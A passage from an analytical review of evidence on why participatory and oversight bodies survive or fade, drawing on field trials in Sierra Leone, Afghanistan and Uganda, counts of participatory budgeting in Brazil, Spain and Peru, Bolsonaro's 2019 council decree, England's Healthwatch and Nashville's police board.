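In these games, too, the same people choose the rule and live under it, whereas police officers rarely help choose an oversight board. Officers who fought the board are most like the students who voted against the fine, and at Brown those students did not at first cooperate more when the fine was chosen by vote than when it was imposed. The experiments therefore give more reason to expect commitment from residents who serve on a board or bring complaints to it than cooperation from the police department.

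### Committees created from outside

Field trials get closer to real institutions because they create actual committees and measure what happens over years. The best long-run evidence comes from Sierra Leone. After the civil war ended in 2002, the government's decentralisation office used World Bank money to run a programme called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio). It set up village development committees, gave each village grants, and tried to bring women and younger adults into decisions that chiefs and older men had dominated.

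Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012), in *Reshaping Institutions*, used a computer to randomly assign 118 of 236 villages to the programme. The other 118 received nothing. Each participating village received $4,667, or about $100 per household, and roughly six months of in-person help spread over three and a half years. Each staff member served six villages, living in one of them and spending about a day a week in each. The organisers required one of the three signatories on the village bank account to be a woman, and they released money only after seeing evidence that women and young people had taken part. The programme spent about as much on training, organising and supervision as it did on grants.

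The programme was a serious attempt to build participation from outside, and its practical side worked. By 2009 the villages had better local facilities and more trade. Villagers confirmed 86.5% of the 273 payments that researchers asked them about from the programme's accounts.

The committees changed little beyond the programme's own projects. Women who had helped manage projects were no more likely to attend or speak at village meetings afterwards. The researchers offered a matching grant for building materials to test whether villages had become better at acting together. Programme villages raised no more money for it than the others. Chiefs had as much control over the new committees as over similar bodies elsewhere.

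These null results are more credible than usual because the researchers wrote down their tests before looking at the final data. They note that with so many measures available, they could otherwise have picked out results to support either of two opposite, wrong conclusions about the programme.

Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, went back to all 236 villages in 2016, eleven years after the programme began. Their findings allow a rare comparison between the survival of committees and the survival of what the committees built:

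| | Programme villages, 2009 | Other villages, 2009 | Programme villages, 2016 | Other villages, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a village development committee | about 86% | 46% | about 60% | 43% |
| Working public facilities, out of 12 types | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The lead in facilities, such as drying floors for crops and huts for birth attendants, was the same in 2016 as in 2009, but the lead in committees fell from about 40 points to 17. The lead in village bank accounts and development plans, which are better signs that a committee is active, shrank similarly. The extra visits from members of the local ward committee had stopped. Casey and colleagues think this fits a "project bubble", in which villages use the new organisation while there is a project to run and then find little other use for it.

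Even the 17 points may overstate how well such committees survive without support. From 2010 the programme gave further grants of $1,300 to 60 of the 118 villages, and it did not choose those 60 at random. Its local staff were also still on the government payroll in 2016. But more than four in ten villages outside the programme had a committee in both years. The data don't show who started those committees, or whether the ones in 2016 were the same as in 2009.

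In the follow-up, the researchers did find a small improvement of 0.066 standard deviations in an index of trust, collective action, inclusion and similar outcomes, roughly enough to move a typical village from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. None of the index's nine components was statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests. Before analysing the new data, the researchers had asked 126 experts to predict the results, and policymakers in Sierra Leone were much more optimistic than academics. Officials who create participatory bodies may sincerely expect too much of them.

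Afghanistan's National Solidarity Programme was much larger. It gave villages grants and had them elect development councils that included women. Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov studied it in 500 villages, half of which joined the programme during the trial. Casey and colleagues describe the short-run results of this trial, and of similar ones in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as broadly like their own.

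The Afghan study's most useful result for designing oversight bodies comes from a later distribution of food aid. Where the elected council was explicitly responsible for the distribution, aid was more likely to reach people in need. Where a council existed alongside the customary leaders and nobody was clearly in charge, its presence seems to have increased the diversion of aid. The councils had the same origin in both cases, so the difference came from whether they had a defined job.

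In a separate comparison, 250 of the villages were again randomly assigned, this time to choose their projects either by secret ballot or in a meeting. Local elites had more influence over the choice in meetings. Markussen and Tyran nevertheless list this trial among those with mixed or insignificant effects of voting.

### Residents who monitor clinics

Village development committees mostly plan and build things. Two trials in Uganda come closer to public oversight, because residents monitored a public service and pressed its staff to improve.

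Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson ran the earlier experiment, published in 2009 as *Power to the People*, at 50 rural clinics across nine districts. In half of the communities, chosen at random, local organisations presented residents with a report card on their clinic. Residents and health workers then met, agreed on what should change and planned how residents would check on progress. About a year later, use of outpatient services was 20% higher in these communities than in the others, and deaths among children under five were about a third lower. A follow-up found that the benefits had persisted several years later, and that a version of the scheme without data on the clinic's performance had no effect.

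Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson then tested a scheme closely modelled on the earlier one on a much larger scale, with 376 health centres in 16 districts and more than 14,000 households. Patients were somewhat more satisfied and treatment improved a little, but use of the centres did not rise and child mortality did not fall. The researchers also found no signs that monitoring by residents had caused the improvement in treatment.

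The larger trial is better evidence of the size of the effect, because child deaths are rare enough that comparing 25 clinics with 25 others can show a big difference partly by luck. The two trials don't strictly contradict each other, since conditions in Ugandan clinics changed between them and there may have been less room for improvement by the second. But a reformer who set up a similar scheme today should probably expect modest gains in service rather than a large fall in deaths.

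Neither trial shows what would have happened if residents had demanded the monitoring themselves. People who had already organised over a bad clinic might have used the report card much more aggressively. They might also have needed it less, because they already knew what was wrong.

### Randomising a movement

All these field trials compare places where outsiders created a body with places where they did not. In Mansuri and Rao's terms, they test induced participation, and none includes a group of villages whose residents fought for a committee and won it. The fading of Sierra Leone's committees is therefore evidence that government-created bodies can struggle to last, but it doesn't show that movement-founded ones do better. Markussen and Tyran note that randomised trials impose institutions by design, so the results may not carry over to places where people choose their own.

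Laboratory experiments do randomise whether people choose a rule, but choosing takes only the press of a button, whereas Chicago's campaigners spent nine years on theirs. That effort could create a stronger attachment than any laboratory vote, or it could leave people exhausted once they had won. The students also had no chance to abolish the fine later, underfund it or take control of it, all of which happen to oversight boards.

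Researchers can't assign a movement to a town at random, but they could assign paid organisers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that organisers work in 100 randomly chosen towns and that campaigns for a police board appear in 30 of them, compared with 10 of 100 towns without organisers. If more boards then survived in the towns with organisers, the organisers would have caused the difference, but it would be unclear whether the campaigns had, because organisers who stayed on would also defend any board the town already had, including one the mayor had created. To separate the effect of founding from that of later defence, the trial would have to withdraw organisers from half of their towns, again chosen at random, as soon as a board existed, and then wait ten years.

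## Counts of which participatory programmes survive and whose proposals are adopted

Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence of how long real institutions last comes from counting how many survive. The largest counts cover participatory budgeting, because hundreds of cities have adopted roughly the same procedure and many have since dropped it. Residents in these programmes mostly choose between public works, such as which streets to pave, and a mayor has less to fear from those choices than from an inquiry into a police shooting. But participatory budgets, like oversight boards, need officials to keep cooperating, and these counts show how often officials stop.

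### The rise and fall of participatory budgeting in Brazil

Participatory budgeting began in Porto Alegre in 1990 and spread over the next decade as the Workers' Party won more cities. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* (Bezerra and Junqueira, 2022) counts 267 municipalities that ran a programme for at least one mayoral term between 1989 and 2016. The number running one at the same time peaked at 137 in the term ending in 2004, then fell continuously until 2016. Large cities were the most likely to try it, and 88% of those with more than half a million people did so at least once.

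Brazil's Workers' Party promoted participatory budgeting but later largely abandoned it. *Political effects on the discontinuation of participatory budgeting in municipalities* cites estimates by Brian Wampler and Benjamin Goldfrank that 88% of the party's city governments had a programme in 1996 and only 13% did in 2020. Participatory budgeting kept spreading outside Brazil, and a 2019 count found almost 12,000 programmes in 71 countries.

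The decline began just after the party won the presidency in 2002, when it could have promoted participatory budgeting nationally. The political scientist Wendy Hunter argued that the party had used participatory budgeting to reach the presidency and then lost interest.

Bezerra and Junqueira give more weight to financial constraints. Residents in these programmes decide mainly on investment, such as roads and drains, because the law already commits most other spending. A fiscal responsibility law of 2000 restricted borrowing, and other national rules reserved revenue for health and education. Municipal investment fell by 21.7% between 1998 and 2004. Cities could still pave a street that residents had voted for, but projects that needed land or outside funding were often unfinished when the mayor's term ended. On this account, residents grew frustrated and mayors stopped seeing much electoral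 benefit in the programmes.

Bezerra and Junqueira followed municipalities with more than 50,000 people through five mayoral terms, from 1997 to 2016. Municipalities with larger budgets per resident were more likely to start a participatory programme and to keep one. Those that devoted a larger share of their spending to investment were also more likely to keep an existing programme, but not clearly more likely to start one.

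The effect of investment is fairly small. The article's coefficients imply that a municipality with an average budget per resident would be about 4 percentage points more likely to keep its programme if it spent 15% of its budget on investment instead of 10%. The simpler version of the model also shows a drop of 29 points between the 2001–2004 and 2013–2016 terms that party, population and measured budgets don't account for. Red tape in public purchasing, which the model leaves out, could explain part of that drop. Money therefore helps to explain which cities kept their programmes, but it explains much less of the overall decline.

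### Parties and organised support

Many Brazilian mayors scrapped their own participatory programmes. In Bezerra and Junqueira's model, for a municipality that is average in other respects, a re-elected mayor who already had a programme has a 29% to 41% chance of keeping it, and a successor from the same party has a 29% to 44% chance. The real rates were probably higher, because cities with programmes tended to be large and to have Workers' Party mayors, and both made a programme more likely.

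Older programmes were more likely to continue, with the chance rising by about 6.5 percentage points for each further term. (The article says "year", but the variable counts four-year terms.) This may be because long-running programmes gain defenders and become part of a city's routine, or because weak programmes end early and only the stronger ones last.

In Portugal, Alves and Allegretti found that most programmes that ended between 2002 and 2012 did so under the same party or coalition that had started them, and sometimes under the same mayor. Fernández-Martínez and Becerril Viera (2022) describe this result in *Participatory Budgeting in Spain and the role of ideology* and add that austerity after the 2008 recession and whether residents could make decisions or only give advice seem to have mattered more than a change of party.

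Fernández-Martínez and Becerril Viera checked whether 231 Spanish programmes that ran between the 2015 and 2019 local elections ran again afterwards. By mid-2022, 136 of them (59%) had. Neither a change in the mayor's party nor a stable council majority made a clear difference. Programmes were more likely to continue under left-wing mayors, whether the left had just taken office or already held it. Their odds of continuing were 1.93 times as high as under right-wing mayors. If half of the programmes under right-wing mayors had continued, for example, odds of that size would mean that about two thirds continued under left-wing ones.

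The Spanish analysis is preliminary, and its result for ideology is not significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.077). More than a third of the programmes came from earlier publications, so well-known ones may be over-represented. Some of the 95 may have resumed before the term ended in 2023.

In Brazil, *Political effects on the discontinuation of participatory budgeting in municipalities* reports a different pattern for 2000 to 2016. Programmes were more likely to end when the mayor's party changed, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. They were also more likely to end when a left-wing party took over and less likely when any other party did, which surprised the researchers. One explanation they suggest is that left-wing mayors moved participation into municipal policy councils, which were spreading at the time. The data call for some caution because the article reports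 programmes in 119 municipalities between 1992 and 2016, fewer than the 137 that Bezerra and Junqueira count at the 2004 peak alone, even though both use the same census.

The same article includes a rough test of organised support. Cities that adopted participatory budgeting had more civil society organisations than cities that never did, but the number of organisations made no significant difference to whether a programme ended. This is weak evidence against the constituency hypothesis, because the count is one fixed figure for each city across the whole period and doesn't show whether any of the organisations cared enough about participatory budgeting to protest if it were cancelled.

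### A comparison with US agencies

A loss of 41% of programmes from one term to the next is high. Lewis's count found that a larger share of US federal agencies had ended, 59%, but the oldest of them had half a century in which to end. If Spanish programmes kept ending at the rate seen after 2019, 65% would be gone after two four-year terms. The true figure would probably be lower, since programmes that have already lasted a while seem less likely to end.

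A participatory budget is also easier to end than an agency, which has staff and offices and may have a statute to protect it. A participatory budget can disappear because nobody at city hall schedules next year's meetings. An oversight board with its own investigators is probably closer to an agency in this respect, while a volunteer advisory panel is closer to a participatory budget.

### Peru's national mandate

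Unlike Brazil, Peru has required participatory budgeting by national law since 2003, and the procedure has survived. In a book review, *Thamy Pogrebinschi. Innovating Democracy?*, Goldfrank (2024) writes that more than 1,000 Peruvian regional and local governments run participatory budgeting every year, with over 100,000 participants in total. That is roughly 100 people per government, so many of the meetings must be small.

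The contrast between the two countries fits the legal-footing hypothesis. This is only one pair of countries, and they differ in many other ways, but Bezerra and Junqueira similarly think that local programmes in Brazil would have needed some national rule or incentive to survive once investment money became scarce.

A legal mandate can keep a participatory procedure going without making it effective. McNulty's *Democracy From Above?* studies 17 developing countries whose national governments passed laws between 1985 and 2015 requiring citizen participation in regional or local government, and devotes a chapter to Peru's law. Residents became more involved in local decisions, and under some conditions governments became more effective and responsive. However, the new forums failed to bring in marginalised groups, such as women and indigenous people, and didn't reduce corruption. Results were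 better where officials funded training and technical help, where civil society was fairly well organised, and where established parties could limit the trading of favours for votes.

One of McNulty's examples comes from Guatemala, where a 2002 law gave community councils a part in development planning. In the district of San Miguel de Escobar, eight farm workers met every week to discuss what their community needed. After a deadly flood in 2010, they began asking the mayor for better drainage and a health clinic. The mayor turned them down because they belonged to the wrong party. They kept meeting, and at election time they got the mayoral candidates to pledge their support. A survey of Guatemalan councils in those years would have found this one still active, even though the mayor was rejecting its requests.

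Peru's law grew partly out of local practice. Some of the members of Congress who promoted it were former mayors who had run participatory processes in their own towns. The law still counts as government-created without evidence that organised citizens demanded it.

### What the counts record about founders

None of these researchers separated programmes that residents had demanded from programmes that officials thought of themselves. The closest most of them came was to record which party held the mayor's office:

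| Researchers | What they counted | What they recorded about origin |
|---|---|---|
| Bezerra and Junqueira | Programmes in Brazil, 1997–2016 | The mayor's party |
| *Political effects on the discontinuation of participatory budgeting in municipalities* | Programmes that ended in Brazil, 2000–2016 | The mayor's party |
| Fernández-Martínez and Becerril Viera | Programmes in Spain before and after the 2019 elections | The mayor's party |
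| Alves and Allegretti | Programmes in Portugal, 2002–2012 | The party that started each programme |
| McNulty | National mandates in 17 countries | Nothing to compare, since national governments created all of them |
| Pogrebinschi | 3,744 participatory designs in Latin America | The type of organisation in charge |

Lewis's overall figure for US agencies has the same gap, because it combines agencies that campaigners demanded with agencies that nobody outside government asked for.

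Pogrebinschi's LATINNO database comes closest to a direct comparison because it includes designs run by civil society as well as by governments. In *Democratic Innovation Beyond the State*, a 2023 paper for the Center for International Private Enterprise, Pogrebinschi uses it to argue that state-led participation decreased after about 2015 and that civil society groups and other non-state organisations then took more of the lead, mostly through digital tools. This finding is about who introduced new forms of participation, and it doesn't show that those run by civil society lasted longer.

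The database is free to download and gives start and end years, so anyone could calculate how long the state-led and civil-society-led designs lasted. The answer would be hard to trust, both because the organisation in charge may not be the founder and because Pogrebinschi's coders could enter the year of the last evidence as the end date. City governments tend to leave budgets and minutes behind, but a small group's website may vanish, so civil-society designs could seem to end earlier or later than they did.

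The coders also normally counted each version of participatory budgeting once per country. Face-to-face participatory budgeting in Brazil would still count as a single ongoing case if only one city kept it, so the count would show none of the national decline. Comparisons between countries also miss differences in scale. Goldfrank points out that Peru's participatory budgeting has the same weight in the totals as a two-day hackathon that 100 people attended in Lima in 2015.

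Spain may be a better place to look for an effect of origin. In 2015, candidates linked to the 15M protest movement won several prominent city halls and began creating and reforming participatory institutions. Researchers could compare these councils' new programmes with those that established parties started in the same years under the same national laws. Fernández-Martínez and Becerril Viera recorded each mayor's party family, including a "new left" group, but had too few cases to analyse the left-wing parties separately.

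### Which proposals officials adopt

A programme that survives may still have no effect on decisions. Pogrebinschi's book, reviewed by Goldfrank, reports a positive or partly positive impact on democracy in 97% of the LATINNO cases with reliable evidence. But only 48% of the cases had such evidence, and Pogrebinschi acknowledges that this evidence may over-represent successes.

Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, took a more careful approach by tracing individual proposals. They sampled 39 processes that Spanish municipalities had run, alone or with others, between 2007 and 2011, including participatory budgets, strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off consultations. They randomly selected up to 20 proposals from each process, and in 2014 they used records and 162 interviews to find out what the authorities had done with them. The evidence was reliable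 enough to use for 571 proposals.

The authorities fully carried out 35% of the proposals. They changed or only partly carried out a little under a third, and rejected or abandoned about as many. The researchers then estimated how the chance of full implementation varied with other factors:

| | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Governing politicians and civil servants both fully supported the proposal | 46% | 17% |
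| The proposal challenged existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| The proposal came from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |

Cheap proposals were also adopted more often, as were those with outside funding and those from processes with facilitators, outside experts and good information. Font and colleagues conclude that authorities cherry-pick proposals, and that many of the successful ones would probably have gone ahead without public participation.

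Hindsight could exaggerate the importance of officials' support. The interviews took place three to seven years after the processes, so a councillor may remember having always liked a proposal that went well. Municipal staff were also important informants, although the researchers checked their accounts against other people's. Politicians and civil servants fully supported 78% of the proposals, so most of these can't have been very controversial.

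The municipality's wealth and the governing party's ideology had no significant effect on whether officials adopted proposals. In Fernández-Martínez and Becerril Viera's data, both seem related to whether a programme survives. The two Spanish studies cover different years and kinds of process, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the factors that help a programme survive may differ from those that get its proposals adopted.

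Participatory budgeting has two features that may explain its higher rate. The council usually sets money aside in advance, so it has already accepted that residents will decide how to spend it. Many programmes also let some participants monitor whether the council does what it promised. Font and colleagues didn't test either explanation separately. A police board can't easily copy the first feature, because its recommendations are mostly about conduct and discipline. But it could publish its recommendations and keep asking the department what has happened to each one.

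All 39 processes had a municipality among their organisers, and the researchers didn't record whether residents had demanded any of them. A body founded by a movement might get more of its proposals adopted, because its supporters could make officials face consequences for rejecting them. But it might also make more of the challenging proposals that officials tend to reject.

Adoption rates could therefore rank bodies in the wrong order. Suppose a mayor's advisory panel makes ten recommendations that the police chief was already planning to follow, and the chief adopts nine. A board created under pressure from campaigners also makes ten, all of which the chief dislikes, and the chief adopts three. The panel's adoption rate is 90% and the board's is 30%, but only the board changed the chief's decisions.

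## What happened when governments tried to abolish participatory bodies

Participatory programmes end for many reasons, so a count of closures combines those that a mayor shut down with those that faded from neglect. Comparison is easier when a government tries to abolish many bodies at once. They all face the same opponent in the same months, so which ones survive probably depends on the bodies themselves or on how much the government wanted to abolish each one.

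Brazil's president tried to abolish participatory bodies in 2019. British ministers later tried to close England's patient watchdogs, and Tennessee's legislators overrode police oversight boards across their state. The three governments had very different legal powers, which greatly affected the outcomes.

### Brazil's decree of April 2019

Brazil's national policy councils bring officials together with unions, charities, businesses and campaign groups to advise on a policy area or, in some cases, make decisions about it. President Fernando Henrique Cardoso of the Social Democracy Party created 19 of them, and President Lula of the rival Workers' Party created 41. Even so, the political scientist Valesca Lima wrote in 2019 for the politics site Good Authority that conservative politicians had come to describe the councils as instruments of the Workers' Party.

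On 11 April 2019, Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, signed Decree 9,759. As amended, it abolished federal councils, committees, commissions and similar bodies, whatever their name, from 28 June if they had been established by decree or a lower-ranking rule (Câmara dos Deputados, *Decreto nº 9.759, de 11 de abril de 2019*, 2019). It exempted some technical bodies, such as procurement commissions, and any body that the government had created or altered since Bolsonaro took office on 1 January.

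Ministries had until 28 May to propose re-creating a body. They had to justify having more than seven members, hold meetings online if members lived in different parts of the country, and limit any subgroup to a year. A second decree, issued on 7 May and reproduced in gov.br (2019), revoked the rules for a list of named councils and transferred each council's functions to the part of government that had chaired it.

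The government promised savings, though Lima notes that council members were unpaid and could claim only expenses. Its other reasons were openly political. Oliveira (2022), in *Social participation in public policy councils in the "Bolsonaro era"*, quotes Bolsonaro as saying, "We cannot be held hostage by councils", and his chief of staff as calling them remnants of Workers' Party governments.

The number of bodies the decree ended depends on which bodies are counted. Oliveira cites a survey of 2,593 federal bodies from soon after the June deadline. It found that 734 had been abolished and that 996, all linked to federal universities and schools, had been spared. For the other 863, nobody had yet identified whether a law or a decree had created them. Most of the bodies surveyed gave the public no role, so the figures are weak evidence of what happened to participation. Another survey counted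 446 revoked bodies, again including some made up only of officials.

### Why statutes protected councils

In Brazil, as in the United States, only the legislature can undo a statute, and Bolsonaro's decree mostly respected this. The hard cases were councils mentioned in a law but created by an earlier decree. Bolsonaro claimed the power to abolish these too, provided the law didn't specify their functions or membership.

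The Workers' Party challenged the decree in the Supreme Federal Court. The National Human Rights Movement, a national LGBT association and the federal public defender's office joined the case to give their views (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2019). On 13 June, two weeks before the deadline, the court suspended part of the decree. According to the news site Congresso em Foco, six of the eleven justices held that the president couldn't use a decree to abolish councils created by law. The other five would have stopped Bolsonaro from abolishing any council by decree, whether or not a law had created it.

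The majority also protected councils created by decree if a later law mentioned them, as the environmental news site ((o))eco reported in *STF barra parcialmente decreto de Bolsonaro que extingue conselhos no país*, so a single reference in a statute could be enough. ((o))eco listed three statutory bodies at the environment ministry that Bolsonaro's decree left alone, including the National Environment Council. The bodies it abolished included the national commissions on biodiversity and forests, which had no statute.

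This is good evidence for the legal-footing hypothesis, the idea that a body lasts if it is formally hard to abolish. But if one more justice had sided with the minority, councils that rested on decrees would have kept their protection too, and the difference between them and councils with a statutory basis would have been much smaller. Also, a statute protects a council only if somebody goes to court to enforce it. The Workers' Party did so, and the ruling covered every council with a statutory basis, including those that no organised group would have defended.

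### What happened to 103 national councils

*Between Deinstitutionalization and Resilience*, by Carla Bezerra, Debora Rezende de Almeida, Adrian Gurza Lavalle and colleagues, gives the best account of the results. They looked for every permanent federal body that included people from outside government, and found 103. They used official records to trace each one through Bolsonaro's four years in office, noting whether new rules had cut its membership, narrowed its remit or otherwise restricted it. They counted a body as active if it met at least twice in those four years.

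The government revoked 14 of the 103 bodies and did not re-create them. Another 29 stayed active but under substantially worse rules. Twenty-five didn't meet, including five whose rules had also become substantially worse. Only the remaining 35 stayed active without substantial changes.

By these figures, 86% of the councils still existed in law, 62% also still met, and 34% did both and kept their rules. Bolsonaro wasn't responsible for all of the drop between these rates, since most of the 20 dormant councils had apparently stopped meeting before 2019. Councils could also count as active while meeting rarely, and about two thirds of the active ones met no more than four times a year.

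Councils that rested on a statute did better than those that rested on a decree:

| | Rested on a statute | Rested on a decree |
|---|---|---|
| Councils in the study | 54 | 49 |
| Revoked | 2 (4%) | 12 (24%) |
| Kept, but under new rules | 24 (44%) | 25 (51%) |
| No new rules | 28 (52%) | 12 (24%) |

Of the two statutory councils that disappeared, one dealt with economic and social development and the other with transport. Bolsonaro removed them through a provisional measure, which takes effect like a law but lapses unless Congress approves it, as it did in this case. The same measure stopped the work of CONSEA, the national council on food security, by amending the law that governed it. A statute was therefore a strong defence against the president only when Congress did not side with him. Bezerra and colleagues found no case in which Congress passed a law of its own to alter a council.

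New rules affected nearly half of the statutory councils, because a statute often requires only that a council exist and leaves its size, its members and how often it meets to a decree. The council overseeing the national environment fund had 17 members, most of them from outside government. Bolsonaro cut it to five, all of them officials.

Supreme Court justices later disagreed about how far such cuts could go. According to the newspaper Brasil de Fato, Justice Barroso argued that decrees cutting civil society out of environmental councils interfered with society's right to participate. Justice Nunes Marques replied that if the law doesn't fix a council's form, the president may reshape it by decree. On that view, a statute protects a council's independence only if it specifies who sits on the council and who picks them.

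### Which policy areas the government attacked

The government treated councils differently across policy areas. It revoked four of the 17 environmental councils, the highest proportion in any of the main policy areas. Of the 29 active councils whose rules got substantially worse, 11 worked on human rights and 10 on social policy. The council against discrimination towards LGBT people shrank from 30 members to seven, and its new name and remit no longer mentioned LGBT people.

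Councils on economic development and infrastructure survived best, making up 11 of the 35 that were active and unchanged. They had weaker defences than many of the others, but the government had little reason to attack them because their work fitted its plans. Bezerra and colleagues therefore think the government was removing places where its opponents could block its agenda. They reject the common view that Bolsonaro opposed participation as such.

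This makes it hard to use the episode to test whether movements make councils last. Movements for the environment, women's rights and land reform had close ties to the Workers' Party, so the councils they had fought for were probably more likely to be targets. A raw comparison would then be biased against finding that movements help councils survive. Researchers could instead compare councils within the same policy area, but there were only 103 councils in total, so the groups would be very small.

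### Legal design and embeddedness

Bezerra and colleagues count a council's legal design as strong if a statute provides for it and weak if only a decree does. Its embeddedness is how central it is to the work of the people and groups who are active in its policy area and share broad aims. That is close to having a constituency, although it can include officials as well as outside groups. Combining the two gives four types, and the researchers discuss one council of each type in detail:

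| | High embeddedness | Low embeddedness |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong legal design** | Resilient: human rights council | Inert formal: women's rights council |
| **Weak legal design** | Frail embedded: council for the rights of the elderly | Vulnerable: rural development council |

The National Human Rights Council (CNDH) is based on a 2014 statute that took two decades to pass. When the attorney general appointed a conservative prosecutor to replace a sitting member, 176 organisations and networks signed a statement of protest. The council's supporters worked with opposition legislators to block the appointment, and the council elected a public defender instead. The council also defended weaker bodies in an April 2019 statement, which opposed the decree while noting that the council itself was not affected (CNDH, 2019).

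The council for the rights of the elderly also had committed supporters, including a national confederation of pensioners, but a decree governed its powers and membership. The government removed its elected president and cut it from 28 members to six, then raised the number to 12 in 2021. Its supporters held state-level conferences even though the government had cancelled the national one, and they backed a proposal in Congress to annul the cuts. The council survived, but its new president, a government official, gained effective control of the fund it managed.

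The women's rights council has had a statute since 1985. Many of the feminist organisations involved from the beginning resigned their seats during the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff in 2016 and took their campaigns elsewhere. The council kept meeting under Bolsonaro with its rules formally unchanged, but it had little ability to propose policies.

In 2019, Bolsonaro abolished Brazil's rural development council, which dated from a 2003 decree and had seats for rural movements, unions and indigenous communities. The movements were still strong, but the council no longer mattered much to them. They put their effort into marches, food distribution campaigns and work with allies in state governments. A researcher who measured only the movements' strength would have expected the council to survive.

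Comparing these councils in pairs tentatively separates the effects of legal footing and an organised constituency. The women's and rural councils had both lost the active support of movements that had once worked through them, but only the women's council had a statute, and only it survived. Legal footing therefore seems to have decided whether the council continued to exist. The human rights council also had a statute, but unlike the women's council it still had organised groups fighting over who sat on it, and it kept much more of its influence. A constituency may therefore matter more for whether a council does useful work than for whether it formally survives.

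This evidence has serious limits. The database covers legal rules and meetings for all 103 councils, but Bezerra and colleagues could judge embeddedness only in a few that earlier research had described well. They chose these councils to illustrate the four types and already knew what had happened to them, so they could easily have judged a council embedded because it fought back, or isolated because it closed. A fairer test would ask people who knew each policy area to rate all 103 councils as they stood in 2018, without telling them what happened next.

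The two factors may also be hard to separate, since the groups that later defended the human rights council had spent years campaigning for its statute. If embedded groups tend to win statutes, their continuing support could explain some of the 20-point difference in revocations between the two columns of the earlier table. Here it probably explains little of the difference, because the court barred the president from abolishing statutory councils whether or not they had supporters.

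The researchers also did not code who founded each council, which would be hard to do. The human rights council, for example, has a forerunner that dates from 1964, and its present version came out of a long effort by officials, academics and campaigners. The study can therefore test the legal-footing hypothesis fairly well and the constituency hypothesis only loosely. It can't show whether movement-founded councils did better than government-created ones with the same legal footing and support.

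### What came back after 2023

Lula returned to the presidency on 1 January 2023 and repealed Decree 9,759 the same day, according to the text from the Câmara dos Deputados. This ended the general limits on creating councils, but any council whose founding decree Bolsonaro had separately revoked still needed a new legal act to revive it. CONSEA, the food security council, was one that the new government brought back that year.

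Repealing the decree took one signature, just as issuing it had. Each new president can therefore abolish or restore a council that depends on decrees, while a council with a statute may survive a hostile president's term, though weakened. This makes the dormant councils look a little more useful, because when a friendlier government arrived, the women's council still had an office, a legal basis and some members, while the rural council had to start again.

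### England's patient bodies

England has had public bodies to represent patients since 1974, and governments have replaced them three times:

| Body | Years |
|---|---|
| Community health councils | 1974–2003 |
| Patient and public involvement forums | 2003–2008 |
| Local involvement networks | 2008–2013 |
| Healthwatch | 2013 to the present |

Governments created all four, and all had a basis in statute. Statute did not protect the first three, because a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and can change the law. In England, statute mostly determined which procedure ministers had to follow to abolish a body, whereas in Brazil it protected the councils from the president.

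Whether these replacements count as abolitions depends on the definition. The country has had some official body for patients' views for more than fifty years, so the function has been very durable. But each replacement broke up a set of local organisations that had volunteers, contacts and knowledge of particular hospitals. Reorganising a watchdog every five years could therefore keep it weak.

In 2025 the government announced that it would also abolish Healthwatch, a national body and a network of local organisations that collect people's views of health and social care. The Health Bill of 2026 contained the clauses to do this. The bill reached its final stages in the Commons on 7–8 September, according to a briefing from the Health Foundation, a charity (*Briefing*, 2026). A second briefing from the charity dates the first main debate in the House of Lords to 13 October.

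Fifteen days later, the government dropped the plan. Healthwatch County Durham's *Healthwatch to be Retained and Strengthened* (2026) reported the announcement on 28 October. On 12 November the Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet on the bill, *Health Bill* (2026), to confirm that neither the national body nor the local ones would close. Healthwatch therefore still operates, and ministers plan to add a national quality framework for its local organisations. Local authorities, which commission those organisations, would be legally required to take the framework into account.

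The reversal fits the constituency hypothesis better than the other two. No movement had founded Healthwatch, and its statute could not have stopped a determined government. Patient Safety Learning's *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry* (2026) attributes the health secretary's decision to objections from MPs across the political spectrum. Fairfield and Latham (2026), in *The future of Healthwatch*, describe overwhelming support in the Lords and months of campaigning by Healthwatch organisations across the country. They run Healthwatch in Trafford, near Manchester, so they have an interest in believing that the campaign worked.

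Ministers may have had other reasons for dropping the plan. Yvette Cooper had inherited it from an earlier health secretary, Wes Streeting, and it is easier to drop a predecessor's policy than one's own. The bill's main purposes were to abolish NHS England, the body that runs the health service, and to create a single patient record. Ministers may have given up a minor clause to protect these.

The statute may also have helped indirectly, by slowing abolition. More than a year passed between the announcement and the Lords debate, which gave supporters time to organise. If Healthwatch had existed only by a minister's decision, it could have closed in the summer of 2025.

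Some of Healthwatch's defenders were organisations it is supposed to watch. *Council chiefs welcome decision to retain Healthwatch* (Eichler, 2026) reports support from leaders of local authorities, which are responsible for social care. Fairfield and Latham thank local health and care leaders for their backing. Good managers may want honest information about their services, and a local authority may prefer a local watchdog to one run from London. But they might also value Healthwatch because it rarely causes them trouble. The campaign shows that Healthwatch had supporters, but not whether they wanted strong oversight.

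### Nashville and state pre-emption

Nashville's police oversight board had nearly all the features that should make an institution durable under the three hypotheses. Campaigners had won it, voters had backed it in a referendum, and the city charter protected it. It lasted less than five years before the 2023 state law ended it.

Lawyers call it pre-emption when a higher level of government passes a law that overrides local rules on the same subject. American cities get most of their powers from their state, so a state legislature can usually do this without their consent. Tennessee's law applied equally to boards that campaigners had won and boards that mayors had set up.

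Nashville would look like a success for the legal-footing hypothesis if researchers recorded whether the attacker could change the rule alone. Tennessee's legislature could change Nashville's charter, whereas Brazil's president could not change a statute by himself. In a dataset that ranked charters above ordinances, Nashville would instead look like a failure of strong legal footing.

A movement can be strong enough in one city to win a local board but far too small to defend it in the state legislature. The board had many supporters in Nashville, but the city has only about a tenth of Tennessee's people, and most state legislators don't need votes there. Healthwatch had an organisation in every part of England, so almost every MP had one in or near their constituency.

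Tennessee's legislators took away the power to investigate complaints, which the referendum had won. Their law still allowed review committees, which are roughly the kind of panel a cautious mayor might have set up without any campaign.

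## Case comparisons of movement-founded and government-created institutions

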